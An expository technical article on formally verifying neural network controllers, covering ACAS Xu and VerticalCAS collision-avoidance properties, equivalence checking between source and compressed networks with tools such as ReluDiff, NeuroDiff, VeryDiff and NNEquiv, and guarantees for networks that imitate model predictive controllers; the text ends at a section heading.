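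The solver found a counterexample after 40,102 seconds, a little over 11 hours, and 116,697 splits. The network was also inconsistent with the lookup table at that input. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the solver confirmed it. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining the network would address it.

The solver searched for an input on which the network breaks a rule, without using the table. The comparison with the table came afterwards. The network's output on the counterexample differed from the table's only because the table obeys the rule there.

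Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the rule, which forbade behaviour that turned out to be acceptable. A solver returns the same kind of answer whether the rule or the network is faulty, so a rule that fails on almost every network is worth rechecking before anyone retrains the networks.

### The same questions in seconds

These running times are now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verifiers that uses the ten properties as a standard benchmark. The benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, which makes 186 questions, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

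The fastest programs often needed two seconds or less. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network on which it proved property 1, and it never settled property 7. The speedup comes partly from hardware, since all three programs ran on servers with a graphics processor, and partly from changes in the method.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN works. The program encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a straight-line bound on the network's output, whose extreme value over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the program cuts the box into smaller boxes, where the lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

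The three-node function shows the effect. The aim is again to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, simple lines give the bound 10x, which allows an output of 10 and proves nothing. Now cut the range at 0.5:

- **From 0 to 0.5**, the second and third ReLUs are 0. The first is at most 0.2x, the height of the line that joins its two end values. The output is therefore at most 2x, which is at most 1.
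- **From 0.5 to 1**, the first two ReLUs pass their inputs on. The third is at most 0.8(x − 0.5), again the line between its end values. The output is therefore at most 6 − 10x + 8(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x, which is at most 1.

Two boxes prove the rule, and the program never had to pick a case for the third ReLU.

The solver's speed depends on the network. ACAS Xu networks are small, with only five inputs. The competition included 60 questions about image classifiers because they were difficult, and the best program settled 63% of them.

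A fast answer can also be wrong, and three other programs received penalties on the ACAS Xu questions for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample but not a proof. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must therefore produce a valid counterexample, or the organisers accept the other program's proof. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal. Until then, the best evidence for the 139 positive results is that three different programs reached all of them.

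### Rules from the motion of the aircraft

When verdicts are available in seconds, the source of the rules matters more. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe situations where people had a clear idea of the right advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) instead calculated their rules from how aircraft move, in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*.

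They built a simplified, open-source system called VerticalCAS, loosely based on an early prototype of the airliner version of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, not to turn. They computed a table for it and trained nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes as input the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the climb rates of both aircraft, and the time until the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

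The simplest case is an ownship that follows one advisory throughout. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. A pilot who does the minimum accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, a, until the climb rate reaches the target w, and then holds it. If the climb rate at the start is v, the ownship's height gain after t seconds is

½at² + vt while it accelerates, and

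wt − (w − v)²/(2a) after that.

Here w is 25 ft per second and a is about 8 ft per second squared. An ownship that starts in level flight gains 211 ft in ten seconds. If an intruder is flying level at the ownship's original altitude and the two lose horizontal separation by then, the intruder will be more than 100 ft below, so the advisory is safe. With only five seconds left, the ownship gains 86 ft, which is not enough to prevent a near mid-air collision.

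This test is too strict, because the system issues a new advisory every second and can correct a bad one. Julian and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which Jeannin and colleagues had developed for the airliner table. An advisory is *safeable* if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, a strong reversal or a stronger advisory can still prevent a near mid-air collision. The calculation covers both extremes of the ownship's possible motion during that second. In some states no advisory is safeable, so the rule is that the network must never issue an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. A controller that always follows this rule will avoid every intruder that starts in a safeable position, provided that pilots respond without delay.

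Reluplex accepts only straight boundaries, while the formulas above give curves. Julian and colleagues made three changes:

1. They divided the ownship's climb rates into 100 ranges, each 2 ft per second wide, and used the worst rate in each range.
2. They replaced the curves with short straight segments, placed so that the unsafe region could grow but not shrink.
3. They cut the region into slices with one straight edge above and one below, and made each slice a separate question.

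Enlarging the unsafe region with straight segments keeps every proof valid, but the solver might return an input from the added strip. To check for this, Julian and colleagues varied the segment length from 0.125 to 2 seconds for one network, and also placed the segments so that the region shrank. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time, so the approximation accounts for few, if any, of them.

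In the main experiment, Reluplex answered 42,032 questions in 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples. The paper reports this as 9.14%, but the counts give 9.41%. In 2,605 of the counterexamples, about two thirds, the unsafe advisory was "clear of conflict". Some of these are clearly dangerous. In one, the aircraft are seconds from a collision.

Many others lie on the border between two advisories. For example, the ownship may be able to avoid an intruder by climbing if the intruder is slightly lower and by descending if the intruder is slightly higher, with one exact point where the two unsafe regions meet. The network has to switch advisories exactly at that point, because switching a foot too early or too late breaks the rule and no third advisory is safeable nearby. Julian and colleagues conclude that no network could do this everywhere. The specification is therefore partly at fault,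 as it was with property 2. They propose a new rule, "safeable2", based on states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some room to switch.

These results don't measure how far the networks depart from their source, because Julian and colleagues report results only for the nine networks and not for the table on the same regions. The networks may have learned some of the 3,957 errors from the table, which is plausible because Jeannin and colleagues found errors of this kind in the airliner table. Looking up the 3,957 inputs in the VerticalCAS table would separate inherited errors from new ones, and would take far less computing time than finding the inputs did.

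### Putting the table into the question

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compared networks directly with the table for an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They compressed the table, which has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB, into 50 networks totaling 792 kB. The networks choose the right advisory in 94.4% of the table's states.

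For each network, the comparison went as follows:

1. Group neighbouring grid points at which the table gives the same advisory.
2. Cover each group with boxes that contain no grid point with a different advisory. The table uses the nearest grid point, so its advisory is the same everywhere inside a box.
3. Ask a solver whether the network prefers any other advisory anywhere in the box. The solver was Marabou, a later program from several of the people who developed Reluplex.
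4. If it does, divide the box into four and ask again, until the pieces span 5% of the range of each input. Then add up the volume of the pieces in which the network always gives the table's advisory.

The table gives the right answer for each box, so no one has to write a separate rule for what the network should do. Every counterexample is an input on which the network departs from the table.

Irfan and colleagues left out five networks whose training data contained only "clear of conflict", since a constant could replace them. For the other 45, they checked a random sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all. The solver took a median of three seconds per question. For the median network, the proofs covered 99.66% of the sampled boxes' volume. Coverage was above 95% for 41 networks, but only 67.03% for the worst. Every network departed from the table on some inputs inside the boxes.

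The median of 99.66% applies only to the boxes that the solver checked, not to all inputs. The boxes deliberately leave out the borders between advisories, where a smooth network is most likely to differ from a table with sharp steps, and they also leave out some gaps away from the borders. Nor can the sample show with certainty that the networks match the table in the 99% of boxes that the solver did not check. A full comparison would also have to cover the gaps, for instance by running the same check on every cell of the table.

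### Why a list of properties cannot establish a match

A counterexample to a property proves that the network differs from its table if the table gives a different advisory at that input. Proving properties shows that the two agree only if those properties determine the right action for every input, which the ACAS Xu properties are far from doing.

Property 3, for example, applies to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away that are almost exactly ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship, with both aircraft near their top speeds. It covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input space, calculated by multiplying the shares of the five input ranges. Property 4 requires a relative heading of exactly zero, so its region has no volume. Both situations are dangerous and worth checking, but a proof of either property doesn't cover an intruder at 2,000 ft. Property 7 covers the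 whole input space of its network, but it only requires that the network never advise a strong turn, so a network that always returned "clear of conflict" would pass.

The list also contains only properties 1 to 4 for 40 of the 45 networks, because properties 5 to 10 apply only to the other five. Those four properties are all about "clear of conflict", and none specifies which way to turn. If someone swapped left and right in the outputs of those 40 networks, the altered networks would disagree with the originals on every turn they advise, and would often steer the aircraft towards the intruder. Yet the costs of "clear of conflict" would be the same as before, and so would the results for all four properties.

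More properties would catch this fault, but it is hard to know when the list is long enough. Developers of conventional aviation software partly address this problem by measuring how much of the program their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may point to a missing requirement or an unintended function. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that this measure fails for neural networks because full coverage is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements.

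Some controllers have no source policy and can be checked only against a list of rules. Cofer describes a study with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev of a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The network was trained through reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error rather than by imitating a table. Using Marabou, the researchers established that the ownship always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it does not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. They had no source policy to run on the same input, so they could judge the second result only by what they expected a collision avoidance system to do.

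## How can one network be proved equivalent to another?

Sometimes the source policy is a neural network too large or too slow for its hardware. Engineers can *prune* it by removing connections or nodes, *quantise* it by storing its weights with fewer digits, or distil it by training a new, smaller network on its outputs.

A network is easier to compare with than a table because it has an output at every point, so no interpolation rule is needed. The solver takes the equations of both networks, with the same inputs, and the negation of equivalence, for example that some score differs by ε or more. If no input in the region satisfies all these constraints, the networks are ε-equivalent there.

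Equivalence proofs usually cover only a small region of inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says two image classifiers are highly unlikely to agree on every possible input, and suggests requiring agreement only on images close to a given set.

### Why separate bounds are too wide

Let the source be f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and the student g(x) = ReLU(1.9x − 1), with x between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds each network separately computes bounds of 0 and 1 for f, and 0 and 0.9 for g. From these bounds alone, g − f could be anything from 0 − 1 = −1 to 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. But f only reaches 1 at x = 1, where g is 0.9, so a difference of −1 would require the two networks to receive different inputs.

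Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds, but slowly. Proving that the difference stays within 0.15 takes 39 equal pieces when each network is bounded separately. Five inputs split this way would produce 39⁵, or about 90 million, boxes.

Another option is to merge the two networks into one that takes x once and returns g − f, then give it to an ordinary verifier. This keeps the shared input, but the verifier still encloses each undecided ReLU separately. In the example, even the tightest straight-line enclosures give g − f a range of −0.53 to 0.45.

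It works much better to follow the difference itself. Before the ReLU, the student's sum minus the source's is

(1.9x − 1) − (2x − 1) = −0.1x,

which lies between −0.1 and 0. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart and never reverses their order, so g − f also lies between −0.1 and 0. This range is exact, and it took a single pass over the whole input range.

Verifying a merged network can fail even when the two original networks are identical. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) merged a network with a copy of itself and used two leading verifiers of the time to try to prove that the outputs were the same. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly cannot prove it however long it runs, because it does not refine its bounds.

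### Following the difference through the layers

ReluDiff takes two networks with the same layers and nodes, pairs each node with its counterpart, and goes through both networks in step. This approach is called *differential verification*. Let v be the values that enter a layer of the source, u the values that enter the same layer of the student, and d = u − v. If the source's layer has weights W and constants b, and the student's has W′ and b′, the difference after the weighted sums is

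(W′u + b′) − (Wv + b) = W′d + (W′ − W)v + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the differences between the two networks' weights and constants in this layer. If the student is a close copy, all three terms stay small. If the final range is still too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region in two along the input that most influences the difference, then starts again on each half.

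Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three that read handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection, and one that recognises human activities from phone sensors. They made each student by truncating the source's weights from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems within 30 minutes each, while ReluVal and DeepPoly each proved at most 413. On the region of property 4, ReluDiff took 47 seconds for 42 networks, while ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluVal had to split the region into over 66 million boxes, while ReluDiff needed about 66,000.

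ReluDiff used a tolerance of 0.05 for ACAS Xu, where scores range from −0.5 to 0.5. By the 2ε rule, a student within 0.05 of its source on every score is guaranteed to give the same advisory only where the source's best score leads by more than 0.1, a tenth of the range. ReluDiff checks one score per problem, so one proof does not cover all five.

Later the same year, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved ReluDiff in two ways. When a ReLU is undecided, ReluDiff often bounds the difference by two fixed numbers, which discards its dependence on the input. NeuroDiff uses sloping bounds that keep part of this dependence. It also gives some of the undecided differences their own variables, so that they can cancel later. For example, if d lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts d − d between −2 and 2, while keeping d as a variable gives exactly 0.

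Paulsen and colleagues show the effect on a small network with two hidden layers of two nodes each and two inputs between −2 and 2. The student has the same weights, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| With sloping bounds and a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

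On the ACAS Xu problems, NeuroDiff proved every case at a tolerance of 0.05. At 0.01, it left 5 cases unresolved, compared with 52 for an improved version of ReluDiff. The region for property 7 spans its network's whole input range. NeuroDiff proved equivalence over that region in 23 minutes at 0.05, but did not finish within half an hour at 0.01.

*DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next and use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Verifying a merged network also failed here. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, could not prove that two identical networks differ by less than 2.0, while DiffRNN could prove that they differ by less than any tolerance above zero.

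### VeryDiff and zonotopes

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues built a newer tool, VeryDiff, which represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, and contains every point reachable from the centre by moving along each direction by between −1 and 1 times its length. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube.

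In the example with f and g, x runs from 0 to 1, so it can be written as x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is any number from −1 to 1. The source's sum is then 2x − 1 = e, and the student's is 1.9x − 1 = 0.95e − 0.05. Using the same e in both sums keeps track of the networks' shared input. The student's sum minus the source's is −0.05 − 0.05e, which is again between −0.1 and 0.

The ReLUs are harder. Over a given region, each node of a pair may be always on, always off or undecided, which makes nine combinations. In six of them, VeryDiff can compute the difference from what it already has. It has to approximate in the other three, where both nodes are undecided, or one is undecided and the other is always on. Each approximation adds a new direction to the zonotope. In the example, both nodes are undecided, so VeryDiff replaces the difference with −0.05 + 0.05e′, where e′ is a new number between −1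 and 1. The range is still −0.1 to 0, but the difference no longer depends on x. In a deep network, many such approximations add up. VeryDiff splits the input region to counter this, but splitting does not guarantee a verdict.

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with four other tools on the task of checking whether pruned ACAS Xu and MNIST networks were ε-equivalent to the originals. Some of the networks had been retrained after pruning.

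| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexample | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not tested | not tested |

On the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. Most of its advantage on MNIST comes from tracking the difference, which let it prove about 15 times as many cases as it did with tracking switched off. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, and Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because it also searches directly for inputs that violate the property. Someone who expects the student to fail may therefore be better off starting with α,β-CROWN.

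NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so Teuber and colleagues compared it with VeryDiff separately. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu cases and NeuroDiff 121.

### Same action, and confidence

For a controller that picks the best-scoring action, the natural property to prove is same-action equivalence, meaning that both networks pick the same action for the same input. Tracking the difference between the networks does not help to prove this, and it slowed VeryDiff down in experiments by Teuber and colleagues.

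A case with two actions shows why. Suppose the source prefers the first action by a lead of m, and the student's lead for that action is m + d, where d is the difference between the two leads. The student picks the same action if m + d is positive. If the verifier has proved only that d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and m can be anything down to zero, then m + d could be as low as −0.1 and the proof fails. Narrowing the bounds to ±0.01 would not help, since m + d could still be −0.01. As long as the bounds allow d to be negative, they cannot prove that the networks agree where the source is close to a tie.

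The property is easier to prove if it only covers inputs where the source's lead is at least t. If d is at least −0.1, any t above 0.1 is enough, and a tighter bound on d extends the proof to smaller leads.

Teuber and colleagues express the lead as a confidence. Many classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

confidence in action i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

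A student network is *δ-Top-1 equivalent* to its source on a region if it picks the source's action wherever the source's confidence is at least δ. The student's confidence can take any value.

To check this, VeryDiff translates the confidence back into a lead. If action i has a confidence of at least δ, all other actions together have at most 1 − δ, so any single one of them has at most 1 − δ as well. The ratio of two confidences is e^(zᵢ − zⱼ), which gives

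zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

A confidence of 90% thus means a lead of at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and 99% means at least 4.6. The translation is exact for two actions, but with more it also includes some less confident inputs. For five actions and δ = 0.9, the confidence can be as low as 69%. The proof remains valid, but it has to cover more inputs than the property requires.

| Property | Condition at every input in the region | Does tracking the difference help? | Complexity |
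|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | scores differ by less than ε | yes | coNP-complete |
| Same-action equivalence | same best action | no | coNP-complete |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | same best action where the source's confidence is at least δ | yes | coNP-hard |

Teuber and colleagues tested the confidence-based property on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18, and VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster on the cases both solved. For three of the networks, neither tool could prove equivalence below 99.99999% confidence, so those proofs guarantee little.

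ACAS Xu scores are costs, not inputs to a softmax, so a designer would have to set the lead t directly. The proof would then not cover any state where two advisories have similar costs. Julian and colleagues found that the table has many such states, including all those on the borders between advisories. A separate method would have to check those states or show that either advisory is safe there.

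The choice of property also matters when engineers compress in stages, for example from a table to a large network and then to a small one. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) points out that same-action equivalence is transitive, so if the first policy matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. With ε-equivalence, the tolerances add up. Two stages, each within 0.05, only guarantee that the last policy is within 0.1 of the first.

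### Students with a different architecture

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff all rely on pairing the nodes of the two networks. A pruned network is easy to pair with the original, because a removed connection can be treated as one with a weight of zero, and a removed node as one whose incoming weights are all zero. VeryDiff can also pad a narrower layer with such zero-weight nodes, but it needs both networks to have the same number of layers.

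A distilled student often has fewer layers than its source. Even if the layers match, pairing nodes by position may be meaningless, because a network trained from scratch can put its nodes in any order. For example, with x between 0 and 1, a source might have the nodes A = ReLU(2x − 1) and B = ReLU(1 − 2x) and the output A + B, while the student has the same two nodes in reverse order. The two networks compute the same function, but a tool that pairs nodes by position compares A with B and B with A. Each of these differences ranges from −1 to 1, so a tool that keeps only the ranges puts the difference between the outputs at −2 to 2, the same result as bounding each network separately.

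In a 2021 study, Teuber and colleagues retrained ACAS Xu networks without changing their architecture. The average weight changed by about 0.48, compared with 0.00009 when they only truncated the weights. ReluDiff quickly proved that the truncated networks were equivalent to their sources, but for the retrained networks it was slow at loose tolerances and timed out at tighter ones.

Other methods need no pairing. The most general is to give the equations of both networks to a standard solver. Eleftheriadis and colleagues used a solver called Z3, which confirmed that two identical networks, each with two layers of 2,000 nodes, were equivalent. But when they changed two of the 7,960 weights in a much smaller network, Z3 returned no result within ten minutes.

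Their other examples include networks that imitate an optimiser that keeps a car in its lane. They compared three versions of one network, saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. Z3 took two seconds per pair to find an input on which the steering angles were not exactly equal. It could not determine within ten minutes whether the angles ever differ by more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees).

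Mixed-integer programming is a more specialised encoding. It gives each ReLU a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·s and y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

These conditions force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Everything else is linear, so a commercial optimiser can search for the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. MILPEquiv uses this method. Its original tests used pairs of networks with at most 84 ReLUs in total.

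A third approach is *geometric path enumeration*, which Tran and colleagues devised for checking single networks. The 2021 study by Teuber and colleagues extended it to two networks in a tool called NNEquiv:

1. Push the whole input region through the source. At each undecided ReLU, cut the region into a part where the ReLU is on and a part where it is off.
2. Push each resulting piece through the student, and cut it again wherever one of the student's ReLUs is undecided.
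3. On each final piece, both networks are linear functions of the same input, so the largest difference is easy to calculate.

For f and g, the source cuts the range at x = 0.5 and the student at x = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526:

| Piece | f | g | g − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.526 | 2x − 1 | 0 | −0.053 to 0 |
| 0.526 to 1 | 2x − 1 | 1.9x − 1 | −0.1 to −0.053 |

The result is again −0.1 to 0, and computing it did not require matching the student's nodes to the source's.

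The middle piece is a weakness of the method because such pieces get thinner as the two networks become more alike, and every pair of similar ReLUs can create more of them. Thin pieces cause rounding problems. In one case, the linear solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, so NNEquiv now uses exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it. Path enumeration therefore performs worst when comparing a network with a copy whose weights have been truncated, which is where ReluDiff performs best.

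Cutting at every ReLU is slow. NNEquiv took 54,390 seconds for nine test problems when it did so, and 1,553 seconds when it used over-approximation and cut only where needed. Four of the nine problems compared an ACAS Xu network with a retrained network or a smaller distilled student, with a tolerance of 0.05:

| Source and student | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|
| First network, retrained | 167 s | no answer in 3 hours |
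| First network, smaller student | 85 s | no answer in 3 hours |
| Second network, retrained | 327 s | no answer in 3 hours |
| Second network, smaller student | 109 s | 320 s |

Of these cases, the two smaller students are the closest to a distilled controller, but the proofs cover only part of the input space. Teuber and colleagues trained the students so that they would probably match their sources in some regions, and chose regions of a size that the basic version of NNEquiv could barely handle. They also tested 900 other regions where they knew of a disagreement. NNEquiv found a disagreement within two minutes in 890 of them, while MILPEquiv found one in at most 315.

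General verifiers have since overtaken NNEquiv at proving equivalence. In the 2024 comparison, α,β-CROWN proved 121 ACAS Xu cases on merged networks, while NNEquiv proved 37. Merging also doesn't require the two networks to have similar architectures, so α,β-CROWN is probably the better first choice for a distilled student. The comparison used pruned networks, so it is unclear how much of this lead would remain for students trained from scratch.

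### Why some pairs will always be hard

Finding a disagreement is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Proving that no disagreement exists is in the complementary class, coNP. ε-equivalence and same-action equivalence are coNP-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem in coNP.

Proving equivalence is hard even when one of the networks is trivial. Suppose the source returns zero for every input. Then the student is ε-equivalent if and only if its output always stays between −ε and ε. Checking this is an ordinary verification problem for a single network, and such problems are known to be hard. A fast method for comparing any two networks would therefore also be a fast method for verifying any single network.

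Teuber and colleagues proved that verifying δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard as verifying the other two properties. They could not show that the problem belongs to coNP, because the argument they used for those properties does not work with the exponentials in the softmax function.

These results concern the worst case. The time needed to check a particular pair depends on how many ReLUs are undecided over the region, how large the region is and how similar the networks are.

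### How large the networks can be

In the largest pair tested in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments, each network had 4,096 hidden nodes in four equal layers. The student was a copy with truncated weights, and each region was a single image whose pixels could vary slightly. ReluDiff proved 22 of 100 cases when every pixel could change by 3 of 255 grey levels. NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 levels. This advantage is larger than it sounds because the image has 784 pixels, so the region's volume grows with the 784th power of the change.

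The ACAS Xu students were distilled from networks with 300 hidden nodes and only five inputs. Having so few inputs makes it practical to divide up the input space, an advantage that a controller reading camera images would not have.

In 2026, several groups extended difference tracking to checking whether a single network gives similar outputs for two similar inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, built TwoSafe on top of VeryDiff. The previous best method could handle 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handles networks with one layer of 500 or six layers of 50. They also checked the core of their soundness proof by computer, which reduces the risk of an error in the theory, though not in the program.

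Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, improved how a verifier splits such a problem. Their tool, SABRE, splits on which node of a pair has the larger input, rather than on whether a single ReLU is on or off. Once this is known, the difference after the ReLU must lie between zero and the difference before it, as it did in the example with f and g. SABRE solved more of 817 test problems, some of them on ACAS Xu networks, than methods that split on single ReLUs. The same split should work for a source and a student with paired nodes, but they tested it only on problems that compare one network's behavior on two inputs.

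*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses a merged network, which joins a full network to a candidate "circuit", a small part of the same network that is meant to explain its behaviour. A verifier then proves that their scores for the correct class differ by at most a set tolerance for all inputs near a given input. The circuit is a kind of compressed student, but it is cut out of its source, not trained to imitate it.

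Some methods handle much larger networks, but they only check whether two programs implement the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents one such tool, Emerge. It applies rewrite rules, which replace part of a calculation with another that always gives the same result, until the outputs of the two programs coincide. This could confirm that the software on a device computes the same function as the trained student. It can't compare the student with its source, because distillation produces a different function and exact rewrites can't turn one function into another.

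## What changes when the source computes continuous commands by optimisation?

Many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle or a coolant flow, instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Engineers often use *model predictive control* (MPC) for this. At each step, an MPC controller uses a model of the system to search for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function while keeping every state and command within its limits. It applies only the first command, then plans again at the next step.

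Computing a command by optimisation can take longer than the system can wait. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) designed an MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor that needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. The controller took 0.71 seconds on average to compute one, while a network trained to imitate it took 3 milliseconds.

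If the model is linear and the cost quadratic, engineers can instead solve the problem in advance for all states. The solution is a set of regions, each with its own linear formula for the command, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of limits. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) cites a system with two states for which the stored regions took up 518 kB and each command took 12.9 milliseconds to compute, while a network needed 17 kB and 1.5 milliseconds.

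A network and an optimiser will almost never return exactly the same number, so a match means that the student's command stays within a tolerance η of the source's in every permitted state. This is ε-equivalence applied to the command itself. However, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that small errors alone do not generally guarantee that the system stays within its limits or remains stable.

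### From a small error to a safe controller

The student's command equals the source's command plus an error d no larger than η. The system therefore behaves exactly as it would if the source controlled it and its commands were disturbed by d. If the designers have proved that the source tolerates every disturbance up to η, their proof also applies to the student.

Take a system with a single state x, the deviation from a target, and a command u between −1 and 1:

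next x = 1.2x + u.

Without control, the deviation x grows by 20% per step. It must stay between −4 and 4. The source plans one step ahead and chooses the command that brings the next x as close to zero as possible. That command is −1.2x, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

At x = 4 the source commands −1, and the next x is 4.8 − 1 = 3.8. With a disturbance of up to η, it is at most 3.8 + η, so the system stays within its limit if η is at most 0.2. Now compare two students:

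- **Errors of up to 0.1.** In the worst case, x goes from 4 to 3.9, then 3.78, and so on. After at most 12 steps it is within 0.1 of the target and stays there. The source alone takes 9 steps and reaches the target exactly.
- **Errors of up to 0.3.** At x = 4 the student may command only −0.7. Then x goes to 4.1, 4.22 and 4.36, and the system runs away.

The better student's errors do not accumulate as in the T²ε bound for imitation learning, because the tolerance holds in every permitted state, including those only the student visits. But the tolerance does not guarantee that x reaches zero, since an error of 0.1 can hold x at 0.1 forever. Hertneck et al. and Schwan et al. therefore switch to a simple, provably stable controller near the target.

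### The price of a tolerant source

An MPC source usually plans many steps ahead, often right up to a limit, where the slightest error would break it. Designers therefore make it plan with stricter limits than the real ones. In the example, an error of η shifts the state by η after one step and by 1.2η after two. With a new error at every step, the total shift after n steps is at most

η × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2^(n−1)).

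For η = 0.1, this margin is 0.74 after 5 steps and 3.96 after 12. After 13 steps it exceeds 4, so the source has no permitted states left to plan with.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) uses margins of this kind. For a drone that moves up and down, the margin had removed 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range by step 29 of the plan.

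Margins grow less if the designers take later corrections into account. If the controller in the example can halve any deviation at each step, the margin never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. Hertneck and colleagues rely on corrections like this. Their reactor controller plans 180 steps ahead, and by their formula, the margin at the end of the plan takes up about 27% of the permitted range. They calculate that an older method without such corrections would have required the student to match the source to within 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

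### A statistical bound on the error

Hertneck and colleagues' reactor has two states, temperature and concentration, and the command is the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2. They designed the source to tolerate command errors of up to 0.0051, about 0.26% of that range. The student has three hidden layers, with 2, 50 and 50 nodes, and trained on 1.6 million of the source's commands.

In each run of the tolerance check, the student started from a random state and continued until it came close to the target. The source's command was also computed at every state. A run passed only if the student's command and the source's never differed by more than 0.0051. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed, so about 45 failed.

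The rule of three requires a test without failures, so they used *Hoeffding's inequality*, which allows for some. For p independent runs, the chance that the observed pass rate differs from the true one by h or more is at most

2e^(−2ph²).

Setting this to 1% for 34,980 runs gives h ≈ 0.0087. With 99% confidence, the true pass rate is therefore at least 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare, and an exact calculation for pass-or-fail trials gives about 99.8% from the same counts. But the procedure adds runs until the test passes, and each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. The stated confidence does not account for this, although the looseness of the inequality probably makes up for it.

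The guarantee covers 99% of starting states drawn uniformly at random, but does not identify the rest. A failed run is not necessarily unsafe, because the source may tolerate some errors above 0.0051. The whole procedure, including generating the training data and training the network, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, although Schwan and colleagues give this as the time for verification. The 2023 review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* describes several later methods that use the same inequality.

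### A bound from densely spaced samples

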